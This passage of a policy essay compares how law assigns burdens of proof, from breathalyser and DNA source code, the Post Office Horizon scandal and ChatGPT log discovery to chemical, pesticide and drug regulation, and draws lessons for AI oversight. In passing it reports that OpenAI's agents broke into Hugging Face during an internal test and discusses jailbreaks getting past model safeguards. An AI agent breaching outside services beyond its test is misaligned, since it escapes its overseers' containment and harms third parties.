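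Two justices would have given Underdahl the code as well. Justice Page reasoned that the code produces the reading and the reading decides guilt, so the code's connection to guilt was obvious without exhibits. He also found it odd to deny Underdahl the code when he had already won access to it in a separate case about his driving licence.

The majority's threshold probably didn't stop many drivers for long, because each could copy exhibits from earlier cases. One later driver submitted an expert's declaration and papers from the state's own lawsuit against the manufacturer, CMI, for withholding the code. The trial court found this inadequate, but the Minnesota Court of Appeals held that it met the threshold. By 2012, judges had granted access in more than 4,200 cases, according to the state supreme court's *In Re: Source Code Evidentiary Hearings* (2012).

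A firm hired by the drivers read the code and concluded that the Intoxilyzer gave valid measurements. Other defence experts found that one version of the software could reject an adequate breath as a "deficient sample". The court upheld the numerical results but agreed that a deficient-sample report from that version was unreliable without other evidence. *Breath Tests* (Denning, 2013) says the state "mostly won" the six-year dispute.

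### What experts found in New Jersey

The New Jersey report in Brunner's file came from a challenge by twenty drivers to the Alcotest machine. Its manufacturer, Draeger, at first refused to disclose the source code, so the judge the state supreme court had appointed to hear the evidence relied on black-box tests, which check the machine's readings against samples of known strength. Seton Hall Law School's *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test* reports that New Jersey could not easily have examined the machine's inner workings on its own, because its purchase contract prohibited reverse engineering.

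In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court sent a breath-testing machine's source code to independent reviewers when the manufacturer, Draeger, joined the case in 2007. The court saw "considerable force" in the argument that a machine's inner workings hardly matter if its answers are right, but it ordered the review because a driver could be convicted on a reading alone.

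They found one error that could change a result. The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell that reacts to alcohol. If the readings from the first two breaths are too far apart, the driver blows a third time, making six readings, but the programmer had reserved memory for only four. The machine overwrote the fuel-cell reading from the second breath, and if that was the lowest of the six, it reported the next lowest, to the driver's disadvantage. Black-box tests with steady samples would rarely have exposed this, because they would rarely have called for a third breath. The court thought as many as 5% of real drivers might ordinarily need one. The printed reports still showed all six readings correctly, so the court ordered the state to recalculate the results rather than throw them out.

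The two independent reviewers also missed a formula in the software that corrected for the fuel cell's age. A fuel cell reads too low as it ages, so the software raised its reading by up to a quarter of the gap between the two methods' results. Draeger's programmer, Brian Shaffer, mentioned the correction near the end of his testimony. The court accepted it as scientifically sound, though it undercut Draeger's marketing claim that the two measurements were independent. If two teams of experts can overlook a formula in readable code, an auditor who obtains a model's weights, which nobody can read line by line, will also need help from the developer's engineers and access to its documents.

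A defence expert counted thousands of programming errors. The court concluded that only the memory error could produce a wrong report, and it held that the machine was reliable, subject to conditions. It also ordered the state to have the software corrected so that the machine would again shut down after a catastrophic error.

### DNA software and "particularized need"

In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver along his route. The DNA on the gun did not meet the criteria for ordinary analysis, so the state sent the data to a company called Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, which estimates how much better the data fit the suspect's DNA than an unrelated person's, linked Pickett to the gun.

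Pickett asked for the source code. Cybergenetics offered an inspection under supervision and video surveillance, with handwritten notes only and an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. Its co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that one person would need eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines. He used this estimate to argue against reading the code, but it is also a good reason to let an expert run the code and search it by computer. The trial judge refused the request in 2020.

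An appeals court reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Under its rule, the party resisting disclosure must first show that the material is a trade secret. The burden then shifts to the defendant to demonstrate a "particularized need" for it. The judge considers four things:

- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from experts
- how specific the request is
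- how the court could protect the company's intellectual property
- anything else particular to the case

Pickett met this test without identifying a flaw in TrueAllele. His expert, Nathaniel Adams, had reviewed the code of two rival programs and explained how defects could distort a result. Nobody outside Cybergenetics had examined TrueAllele's code, and experts supporting Pickett said that people linked to the company or to law enforcement had taken part in 35 of the 36 studies validating it. The court ordered access to the code, test records, bug reports and change logs under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. A year earlier, the same court had cancelled an order to disclose the algorithms of a ballistics program because the defendant had not yet offered evidence that he needed them.

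Part of the court's reasoning is open to dispute. It relied on errors in two rival programs that it said came to light when courts forced disclosure of the code. New York phased out one of the programs, its own Forensic Statistical Tool, after a review in 2017. But the vendor of the other, STRmix (2021), objected that laboratory analysts had found its coding error while using the program. If so, that example is a better argument for thorough testing than for reading code. Prosecutors also complained that courts in other states had rejected similar requests for TrueAllele's code, as Cybergenetics reported.

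The *Pickett* test would suit AI disputes because it considers the need for evidence separately from how to protect it. A request for "the logs of cyber tests in the week before release" is specific, which would count in its favor, and a court worried about leaks would tighten the protective order before refusing the request. However, the decision depends on a defendant's constitutional right to a fair trial, which an auditor doesn't have.

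A regulator could still copy the sanction. The prosecutors in Minnesota and New Jersey could keep the code secret if they did not use the evidence it produced. A developer that kept its test records secret could likewise lose the right to cite those tests as proof of safety. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have answered the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex by citing test results it did not release.

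### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, the official law reform body. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. On paper the rule is mild, because it places only a burden of production on the defendant. Once there is some evidence of error, the prosecution must prove that the record is reliable.

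The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in 1999. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. It prosecuted many subpostmasters itself, although it was also the supposed victim. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly sought disclosure about those faults before her trial. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

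Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters based on data from the Post Office's Horizon system. The evidence of error did not fully emerge until about 550 subpostmasters brought a civil suit. Even then, the Post Office resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in May 2024.

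The presumption was only one cause. The Post Office also failed in its duty to disclose material that might help the defence. The presumption made that failure far more damaging, because a defendant without the error records could not meet the burden of producing evidence that would have obliged the Post Office to prove its case.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence on changing the presumption. The ministry suggested limiting any new rule to software-generated evidence and excluding routine material such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. Excluding breathalyser readouts looks questionable after *Chun*. The presumption was still in force when the call closed in April 2025.

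### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduces their articles for ordinary users. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had erased. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in September.

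The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, out of tens of billions, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to run its own search of the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, and that each log was a whole conversation and might contain anything the user had confided.

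Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample on 7 November and declined to reconsider in December. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Both judges relied on three safeguards: the sample was a tiny share of the total, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order would limit who could read the logs. Stein distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose telephone calls the government had secretly recorded, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He also held that the court did not have to choose the least intrusive way to produce the evidence.

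Conversations that contain no copied articles are still relevant because OpenAI argues that its use of the articles is fair use, which depends partly on what people do with ChatGPT. If OpenAI's figure is right, up to 2,000 conversations in the sample concern the publishers' work, but nobody can calculate the rate of copying, or check whether OpenAI's search missed any of these conversations, without the rest of the sample.

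The privacy objection still has force, because software can delete names and email addresses, but someone who describes a rare illness and a small employer may remain recognisable. A neutral expert who searched the sample and reported only totals could have answered many of the publishers' questions while exposing fewer people's conversations. The publishers also had to show only that the logs were relevant, not specific evidence of wrongdoing in them, because their lawsuit had already survived OpenAI's attempt to have it dismissed. An outside auditor with only a suspicion could not count on the same treatment.

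### Hidden processes in patent law and AI training

Some patents cover a way of making a product. The patent's owner can buy a suspicious product and analyse it, but may be unable to see how it was made, since the factory may be closed to outsiders and abroad. Congress addressed this problem in 1988 by adding section 295 to the US Patent Act. A court must presume that the product was made by the patented process if it finds a "substantial likelihood" that it was, and finds that the owner made a reasonable effort to discover the actual process and failed. The burden of persuasion then moves to whoever denies that the patented process was used.

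A substantial likelihood is more than a slight possibility but less than the owner would need to win at trial. The equally important requirement of reasonable effort stops owners from skipping the investigation and makes a manufacturer's refusal to answer questions part of the case against it.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, want courts to apply similar logic to AI training. They worry that a developer could train one model on pirated books, use that model's output to train a second, and continue until no recognisable trace of the books remains. Their proposal would apply only after a court had ruled that the original model's training infringed copyright. A plaintiff would then have to make an initial showing that a later model is "principally derived" from the original, for example because the developer started from the original's weights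 or relied heavily on its output. If the plaintiff did so, the court would presume that the later model is tainted.

The developer could rebut the presumption with records of a clean origin, such as lists of training data, licences and earlier versions of the model. It could also show that it had retrained the model on lawful data or verifiably removed the first model's influence. Mukherjee and Chang would place the burden of persuasion on the developer, because only the developer has these records. To protect trade secrets, it would show documents only to the other side's outside lawyers and experts. If the documents did not settle the matter, a neutral expert could test the model and report conclusions without releasing the weights.

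The comparison with section 295 holds only in part. Section 295 presumes a fact about which process the manufacturer used. Other provisions already make it unlawful to sell the product of a patented process, but they exempt a product that later processing has materially changed, which could well describe a model several generations removed from the pirated books. Copyright liability generally depends on whether the final product infringes, as Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge. Their presumption would therefore create a new kind of liability as well as shift a burden, and they ask judges to adopt it without an Act of Congress.

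The proposal also does not fully escape the circular problem, because the best evidence of derivation is in the developer's training records, which the plaintiff may need before the presumption can arise. A drug may contain impurities typical of one manufacturing process, so a laboratory can find evidence of its origin. By contrast, a model that repeats another model's stock phrases may have learned them from the web. The proposal has no equivalent of the reasonable-effort requirement, though a court could easily add one.

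In AI safety, the reasoning behind section 295 best fits questions about the past. A developer knows, or could have recorded, whether it ran a promised test and what its agents did during it. If an auditor shows a substantial likelihood that the developer skipped the test, asks about it and gets no answer, it is fair to make the developer prove that the test took place, because one dated record could settle the matter. No record could prove that a model will not cause a disaster next year, so a rule that makes developers prove safety must also define how much evidence is enough.

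## Industrial chemicals and pesticides

The law divides the burden of proof differently for an industrial solvent sold in the United States, the same solvent sold in Europe and an American weedkiller, even if they are equally poisonous. From 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed grounds for concern about the solvent before it could order tests. In Europe, the manufacturer must file data before selling it. If EPA raises a substantial question about the safety of a weedkiller already on sale, the manufacturer must persuade the agency to allow sales to continue.

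### Evidence before tests

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 declared that companies should be responsible for developing data about the chemicals they make. However, companies did not have to test a chemical until EPA issued a rule requiring it. To issue the rule, EPA had to find that existing data were insufficient to judge the chemical's effects and that testing was necessary to fill the gap. It also had to find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that companies produced it in large quantities and it reached people or the environment on a substantial scale. Once EPA had the test results, it could restrict the chemical only if it found that the chemical "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk.

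Manufacturers and EPA disagreed over the meaning of "may" in a dispute about 2-ethylhexanoic acid, which factories use up completely in making metal soaps and other industrial products. Animal studies suggested that the acid or its chemical relatives could harm the liver and the foetus. About 400 workers handled at least 20 million pounds of it a year, and EPA inferred that some would get on their skin. The manufacturers replied with a survey of glove use. They argued that EPA needed direct evidence of skin contact and had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not.

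In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, Chief Judge Wald (1988) rejected both arguments. EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that some exposure occurred and that the acid was toxic enough at that level to pose an unreasonable risk. If the agency could already show that the danger was probable, it would have grounds to regulate the chemical and little need to test it. EPA had to rebut the glove survey only if the survey made exposure merely speculative. The agency still needed more than a hunch and had to support its suspicion with substantial evidence in its published record, although another court had described this as evidence of "not fact, but doubt and uncertainty".

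The threshold was reasonable, but the procedure was slow. A committee of government scientists had recommended the acid for testing in May 1984. The last results arrived in June 1988, four months before the court ruled on whether EPA could require them. According to *Chemical Regulation*, a later statement by Congress's audit office, GAO, by 2013 a test rule typically took three to five years to finish, and companies needed another two to two and a half years to carry it out.

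The audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had been recording the results for decades. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals, 14 years after the Act passed. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) gives these figures for chemicals already on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Chemicals on the market in 1979 | about 62,000 |
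| Chemicals that EPA had required companies to test | fewer than 200 |
| Chemicals or groups of chemicals that EPA had restricted under its main power | 5 |

Many of the other chemicals may have been harmless, but EPA often had no way of knowing. In 1998 it looked for six basic kinds of screening data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities. All six kinds were publicly available for only about 7% of the chemicals, and none were for 43%. Companies also had a reason not to run tests, since they had to report any evidence of a substantial risk immediately and usually had none to report if they hadn't tested.

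EPA did better with new chemicals, although companies didn't have to test those either. A company had to notify EPA 90 days before manufacturing one, and EPA could restrict production until it had enough data. GAO counted some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals. In over 1,600 of these cases the company withdrew its notice, sometimes because EPA had asked for tests that would cost more than the product might earn. EPA often had poorer evidence about new chemicals, since it mostly had to predict their toxicity from similar molecules, but it had more influence because the company was waiting to start production.

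### The asbestos ban

EPA began its best-known attempt to restrict an existing chemical, asbestos, in 1979. After ten years and more than a hundred studies, it banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It expected the ban to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how it valued future lives, and to cost $450–800 million.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned most of the asbestos ban. Judge Smith accepted that asbestos dust can cause lung cancer. But TSCA required EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection, so to justify a ban the agency had to show that milder measures, such as warning labels and stricter workplace rules, would be inadequate. EPA had calculated the effects of a ban and of taking no further action, but not of anything in between.

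The court also objected that EPA had not properly studied the substitutes. An engineering study that EPA had commissioned suggested that asbestos-free replacement brakes might perform worse in cars designed for asbestos brakes. Plastic pipe, a likely replacement for asbestos pipe, had cancer risks of its own. The court expected EPA to assess a substitute's danger once companies produced credible evidence of it, but not to investigate every substitute unprompted.

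This part of the decision is persuasive, because a ban is a bad safety rule if it causes more road deaths than it prevents cancers. The court's treatment of costs is more debatable. It highlighted the ban on asbestos pipe, which by EPA's figures would save about three lives at $43–76 million each. For the whole rule, EPA's estimates were roughly $2–5 million per life. Brakes and similar products accounted for most of the benefit, and the judges said they would have been tempted to uphold that part if the companies had disputed only EPA's figures on lives and costs. EPA had weakened its case by counting only 13 years of benefits, although asbestos diseases can take decades to appear.

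After the ruling, the 1989 rule mainly prevented new uses of asbestos, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*. EPA issued no other final restrictions on existing chemicals under the same power between 1990 and 2005. The burden of persuasion was so heavy that EPA had not met it even for asbestos, a notorious carcinogen, and it had far less evidence about most other chemicals.

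### Data before sale in Europe

The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, starts from a rule that it calls "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. Nobody has to suspect the substance first. The amount of data depends on the tonnage, which is a rough measure of how many people might be exposed:

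| Tonnes a year per company | Main information added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Basic properties, irritation, short-term toxicity, a first test for genetic damage |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day toxicity study, screening for reproductive effects, a chemical safety assessment |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day toxicity study, effects on the foetus, long-term effects on aquatic life |
| 1,000 or more | More extensive studies of reproduction and development |

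These are default requirements, and a company can omit a test if it gives an accepted scientific reason. For some of the longer animal studies, the company files a proposal and waits for the agency to approve it, so it can lawfully sell a substance before the study is done. Substances already on the market also had until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register, depending mostly on tonnage.

Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, far more than EPA ever got tested. But in 2018 the European agency found that about seven in ten of the registration files it checked for compliance lacked required information. It tended to choose files that looked weak, so the share among all files was probably lower, but German government scientists who screened files on high-volume chemicals also found widespread gaps.

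The agency first checked only whether a file was complete, without assessing whether its contents were sound. A company could fill a gap by arguing that a test was unnecessary or by using results from a supposedly similar substance. Software did most of this checking until 2016, when agency staff began reading some of the justifications themselves. The agency originally had to examine in depth at least 5% of the files in each tonnage band, and the EU raised the target to 20% in 2020.

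A low inspection rate weakens companies' incentive to do the required studies. If leaving out a study saves a company €100,000 and the agency picks files at random, a 5% chance of a check means the penalty must exceed €2 million to make doing the study cheaper. At a 20% chance, the penalty must exceed €500,000. In practice, the agency usually responded to a failed check by ordering the company to supply the missing data, and the company could normally keep selling in the meantime. For many companies, the worst likely outcome was therefore paying later for a study they should have done at the start.

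REACH also leaves part of the burden with the authorities, who must show an unacceptable risk before they restrict an ordinary registered substance. For a list of especially dangerous substances, the company must instead persuade the European Commission to grant permission. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled permission to sell two lead-based pigments because the Commission had granted it while still unsure whether safer alternatives existed. The court held that such doubts count against the applicant, whereas the Fifth Circuit had counted similar doubts about substitutes against EPA.

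### A substantial question about a pesticide

US pesticide law falls between TSCA and REACH. A manufacturer must submit supporting data and register a pesticide before selling it. If evidence of harm appears later, EPA can begin proceedings to cancel the registration.

A court ruling on the insecticide DDT established how much evidence was needed to start proceedings to cancel a pesticide's registration. In 1969 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group founded by scientists, petitioned the Secretary of Agriculture to cancel the registrations of DDT, which was harming birds and fish. The Secretary, who was then in charge of pesticides, cancelled a few uses and wanted to study the rest. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus* (1971), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government must issue cancellation notices whenever there is a "substantial question" about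 a pesticide's safety. The Secretary had already acknowledged such a question about DDT, so he could not postpone the proceedings until he had an answer.

A manufacturer could demand a hearing before a cancellation notice took effect. The DDT hearings lasted seven months. The hearing examiner recommended keeping DDT's remaining uses, but EPA's administrator cancelled nearly all of them in June 1972.

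The same court explained the division of burdens in *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1976), a case about the insecticides heptachlor and chlordane. EPA had suspended most uses because the chemicals caused cancer in laboratory animals. Their manufacturer, Velsicol, argued that EPA should have to persuade the decision-maker that the chemicals were dangerous. The court ruled that EPA had only the burden of production and that the burden of persuasion stayed with Velsicol. US law divides the burdens in a broadly similar way when regulators withdraw an approved drug.

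An outsider with good evidence could therefore do much more under this rule than the Midas Project could do about GPT-5.3-Codex. The Environmental Defense Fund only had to raise a question about DDT's safety serious enough that the government could not lawfully ignore it, and a court could enforce that duty. It did not have to prove that DDT was unsafe or obtain the manufacturers' records.

The weakness of the procedure is that a pesticide normally stays on sale until the proceedings end. EPA can suspend it sooner if waiting would create an imminent hazard. In an earlier Environmental Defense Fund case about the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin, the court explained in 1972 that suspension requires a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two that the proceedings might take.

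EPA can also demand new studies of a registered pesticide and suspend it if the manufacturer fails to supply them. This power is effective only if the agency is willing to enforce its deadlines. In 2013 EPA ordered AMVAC, the maker of the weedkiller DCPA, to provide more than 20 studies by 2016, including one on the thyroid. AMVAC did not submit the thyroid study until 2022. The study indicated a danger to the foetuses of exposed women, and in August 2024 EPA suspended DCPA, its first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost 40 years.

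### The 2016 reform of TSCA

Congress rewrote much of TSCA in 2016, moving it closer to the other two systems. EPA can now require tests by order, without a long rulemaking process. When it needs data to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one, it no longer has to first find that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk. It must still explain why it needs the data. In 2024 the appeals court in Washington overturned an order for a test on birds because EPA had relied partly on reasoning it had left out of the public record.

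The rules for new chemicals changed more. Before the reform, a company could usually start manufacturing if EPA did nothing for 90 days. EPA must now make a finding about each new chemical before anyone can sell it. If EPA doesn't have enough information, it must restrict the chemical while the company develops the missing data. Missing data now counts against the manufacturer, although the law still doesn't require a standard set of tests for every new chemical.

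Congress also dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and told EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. Rothschild (2024) recounts that some agency staff and environmental groups blamed cost-benefit analysis for the defeat of the asbestos ban. Democrats made removing it from the risk finding their top priority. In return, they accepted the wider limits on state chemical rules that the industry had long wanted.

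Before the new rule for new chemicals, the public bore the risk of any chemical that EPA had not had time to study, whereas now the manufacturer has to wait for EPA's review. Companies have complained ever since about a backlog of reviews that run past the 90-day limit, and GAO examined EPA's missed deadlines in 2023. EPA's reviews of existing chemicals are also long delayed. In June 2026, EPA was introducing a faster way to complete them, which a watchdog warned was a safety shortcut (Borst, 2026, *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews*). Approvals can also lead to lawsuits, as when two campaign groups sued in August over EPA's decision to allow two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*).

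EPA still had the burden of persuasion for restricting an existing chemical, and in September 2026 it lost again in the Fifth Circuit. The court struck down the agency's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a paint-stripping solvent, and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the rule had banned 40 of 53 uses. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) explains that the judges found too little evidence for EPA's analysis and faulted the agency for dismissing information in its own record without a strong justification. EPA had also stopped defending some of the policies behind the rule by the time of the hearing in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025). A restriction that the government must justify is therefore vulnerable to a change of government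 as well as to weak evidence.

A newer, narrower asbestos ban has survived so far without a court approving EPA's evidence. EPA banned several uses of the most common type of asbestos in 2024. Industry groups sued because they thought the rule went too far, while a union and public health groups thought it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, where Judge Engelhardt (2026) held that none of the challengers had properly shown a right to sue. The industry groups had not identified an affected member in their opening brief.

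### What an AI rule could borrow

The pesticide threshold is the easiest part to adapt. A reproduced jailbreak, or a serious incident involving a similar model, could raise a substantial question about a model's safety, and the developer would then have to persuade the regulator that the model should stay in use. But EPA can cancel a pesticide's registration because the manufacturer needed one to sell it. Most AI models need no equivalent permission, so the law would first have to require it, as some proposals would. A regulator also cannot recall weights the public has already downloaded.

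The glove survey has a close parallel in AI when a developer accepts that its model has dangerous abilities but argues that its safeguards keep users from reaching them. Under Wald's reasoning, a regulator could require more tests without proving that someone had already got past the safeguards. It could rely on how people use the model and how similar safeguards have failed, unless the developer's evidence showed that failure was only a theoretical possibility.

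REACH's tonnage thresholds are attractive because a company can tell whether it has crossed one without knowing whether its product is dangerous. An AI law could use the computing power used to train a model, or its number of users. The number of users would be a poor guide to some of the worst risks, because they can arise before release. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. REACH's "no data, no market" rule would not have applied to them, because OpenAI was not selling them. TSCA, which requires notice before manufacture, is a better model for such risks.

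The largest difference is that chemical regulators can rely on accepted test methods. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development publishes guidelines for tests such as the 90-day toxicity study, and its members generally accept one another's results. An official can therefore name the missing study, and a laboratory can estimate what it will cost. A chemical's toxicity also stays the same after the test, whereas a developer can change a model's behaviour by training it further or connecting it to new tools. A new method of attack can also make last month's jailbreak tests obsolete.

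AI testers can measure some dangerous abilities reasonably well, but they have not agreed on a set of tests that would show that a frontier model is acceptably safe. If a law required developers to file "adequate safety data" today, each developer would largely decide what counted as adequate, and officials could confirm only that the file was complete. The law would have to name specific tests, let the regulator replace them quickly as attacks improve, and pay for enough experts to repeat some of the tests.

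## Medicines and dietary supplements

A company must persuade the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A company can sell most dietary supplements, such as vitamins and herbal products, without showing the FDA any evidence, and the FDA must prove that a supplement is too risky before removing it from the market. Until 2004, the FDA treated the stimulant ephedrine as a drug if it was synthetic and as a supplement if it came from a plant.

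### How the burden moved to drug makers

In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. No law had required the manufacturer to test it. Congress responded in 1938 by making companies file safety data for each new drug. However, as FDA's *Final Decision of the Commissioner* recounts, an application took effect, and the company could start selling, unless FDA found that the data were inadequate or showed the drug to be unsafe. FDA had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180.

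This rule nearly let thalidomide onto the US market. In September 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative, which was already popular in Europe. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were poor and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had connected thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 babies worldwide. Kelsey's persistence spared the United States most of the harm. But the company had already supplied tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in what it called research.

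In 1962, Congress changed the default so that a new drug stays off the market until FDA approves it, however long that takes. The maker must also supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which the statute defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. In a controlled study, researchers typically compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't.

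The 1962 law specifies the kind of evidence as well as who must produce it. FDA has traditionally asked for two trials, each with a result so favourable that a useless drug would achieve it by chance only about once in 40 attempts. A useless drug would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts. FDA assumes that a drug doesn't work until the company's data show otherwise. In the terms Cen and Alur use for bias audits, it presumes non-compliance.

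FDA judges a drug's safety by weighing its risks to the patient against its benefits to the same patient, not by applying a fixed threshold. It can therefore approve a highly toxic cancer drug and reject a headache pill with milder side effects.

### Thirty days before a human trial

Congress and FDA also tightened the rules for testing drugs in people, because thalidomide had reached patients as research. Before a company first tests a drug in people, it must send FDA its animal data, manufacturing details and study plan, and wait 30 days. If FDA hasn't objected by then, the trial can begin. The default favours the company, as it did for sales before 1962, but a trial exposes far fewer people to the drug, and doctors monitor them.

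FDA objects by issuing a clinical hold, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines as an order to delay a proposed study or suspend one under way. The main grounds for stopping a first trial in humans are:

- the participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury
- the investigators are not qualified
- the information for investigators is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete
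- the application contains too little information to assess the risks

FDA can stop a later trial on the same grounds, or because the study's design clearly cannot achieve its purpose.

The rule about insufficient information matters most for the burden of proof, because it lets FDA put a trial on hold over a gap in the company's evidence, without any evidence that the drug is dangerous. FDA must first try to settle the problem with the company, and in FDA's experience discussion resolves most potential holds. If FDA imposes a hold, it must reply within 30 days after the company has answered every objection.

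A similar rule for AI would cover dangers that arise before release. OpenAI would have had to file a plan for containing its agents before the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and a regulator could have stopped the test if the plan gave too little detail about the one service that connected the agents to the internet. A company that runs many tests each day couldn't wait 30 days before each one. Drug companies don't have to wait 30 days before every study either. Once a research programme is under way, they can usually start another study as soon as they have filed its plan and an ethics board has approved it.

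### Ephedra and the burden on the government

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 does not require companies to test supplements before selling them. Companies must notify the FDA beforehand only about certain ingredients that were not sold when the law passed. To remove a supplement from the market, the FDA must show that it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label suggests.

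Companies sold ephedra, a plant source of ephedrine, for weight loss and energy. It raises heart rate and blood pressure, and during the 1990s FDA received reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths among users. In June 1997 FDA proposed to keep each serving below 8 milligrams and to warn people not to take it for more than seven days. GAO agreed in 1999 that ephedra could cause serious harm but criticised FDA for basing these particular limits on injury reports. FDA withdrew the limits in April 2000, according to its *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004).

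GAO had a point, because some people who have heart attacks while taking a popular supplement would have had them without it, and injury reports often leave out the dose or the person's medical history. But FDA had little other evidence. The law did not require companies to run trials, and FDA thought it would be unethical to sponsor trials of a product that already had so many reports of serious harm.

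Metabolife International, a supplement manufacturer, kept records of customers' calls, and GAO found that 14,684 of them described at least one adverse event. GAO identified 92 serious events, including heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths. More than a third of the serious cases with a recorded age involved people under 30. In most of those that recorded the amount or length of use, the person had followed the label. Supplement makers had no general duty to send such reports to FDA until Congress created one in December 2006.

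FDA's case became much stronger when it combined the injury reports with other evidence. The research organisation RAND reviewed the reports and found 21 "sentinel events", serious cases with evidence of recent use in which other explanations had been investigated and reasonably excluded. FDA added studies of how ephedrine affects the body, and found that the best evidence of a benefit was for modest, short-term weight loss. In February 2004, almost seven years after the first proposal, it banned ephedra supplements at every dose. This was its first ban on a dietary supplement.

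Nutraceutical Corporation, which sold low-dose ephedra, sued. The Department of Justice's brief in *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach* gives the government's account. Mario Inchiosa, a pharmacologist working for FDA, had calculated from studies of the related hormone epinephrine that even 9 milligrams of ephedrine a day might be dangerous. The trial court thought the calculation too hypothetical to support a ban on products with a daily dose of 10 milligrams or less, and held that FDA could not meet its burden by saying that nobody could identify a safe dose.

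In August 2006 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several western states, reversed that decision. It held that Inchiosa had used sound data and accepted methods, and that FDA had shown that every dose more likely than not posed an unreasonable risk. FDA could weigh risks against benefits without shifting the burden to the company, because FDA had collected the evidence on both. The case returned to the trial court, and in March Cassell (2007) granted judgment for FDA in *Nutraceutical Corp. v. Von Eschenbach*. Two months later, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal.

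The two courts disagreed about who should lose when nobody has done the right study. Under the trial court's approach, the seller benefited from a gap in the evidence that it had little reason to fill. The Tenth Circuit left the burden of persuasion on the FDA but let the agency fill the gap with inferences from a similar substance. If an AI law left the burden on the regulator, the regulator would need the same freedom to rely on evidence about similar models.

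### Withdrawing an approved antibiotic

Even good trials miss rare harms. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of including even one injury. President Kennedy therefore asked Congress in 1962 to let FDA withdraw an approved drug if "substantial doubt" arose about it. Drug makers feared that FDA would change its mind about old data, so they proposed requiring new evidence for a withdrawal, and Congress agreed.

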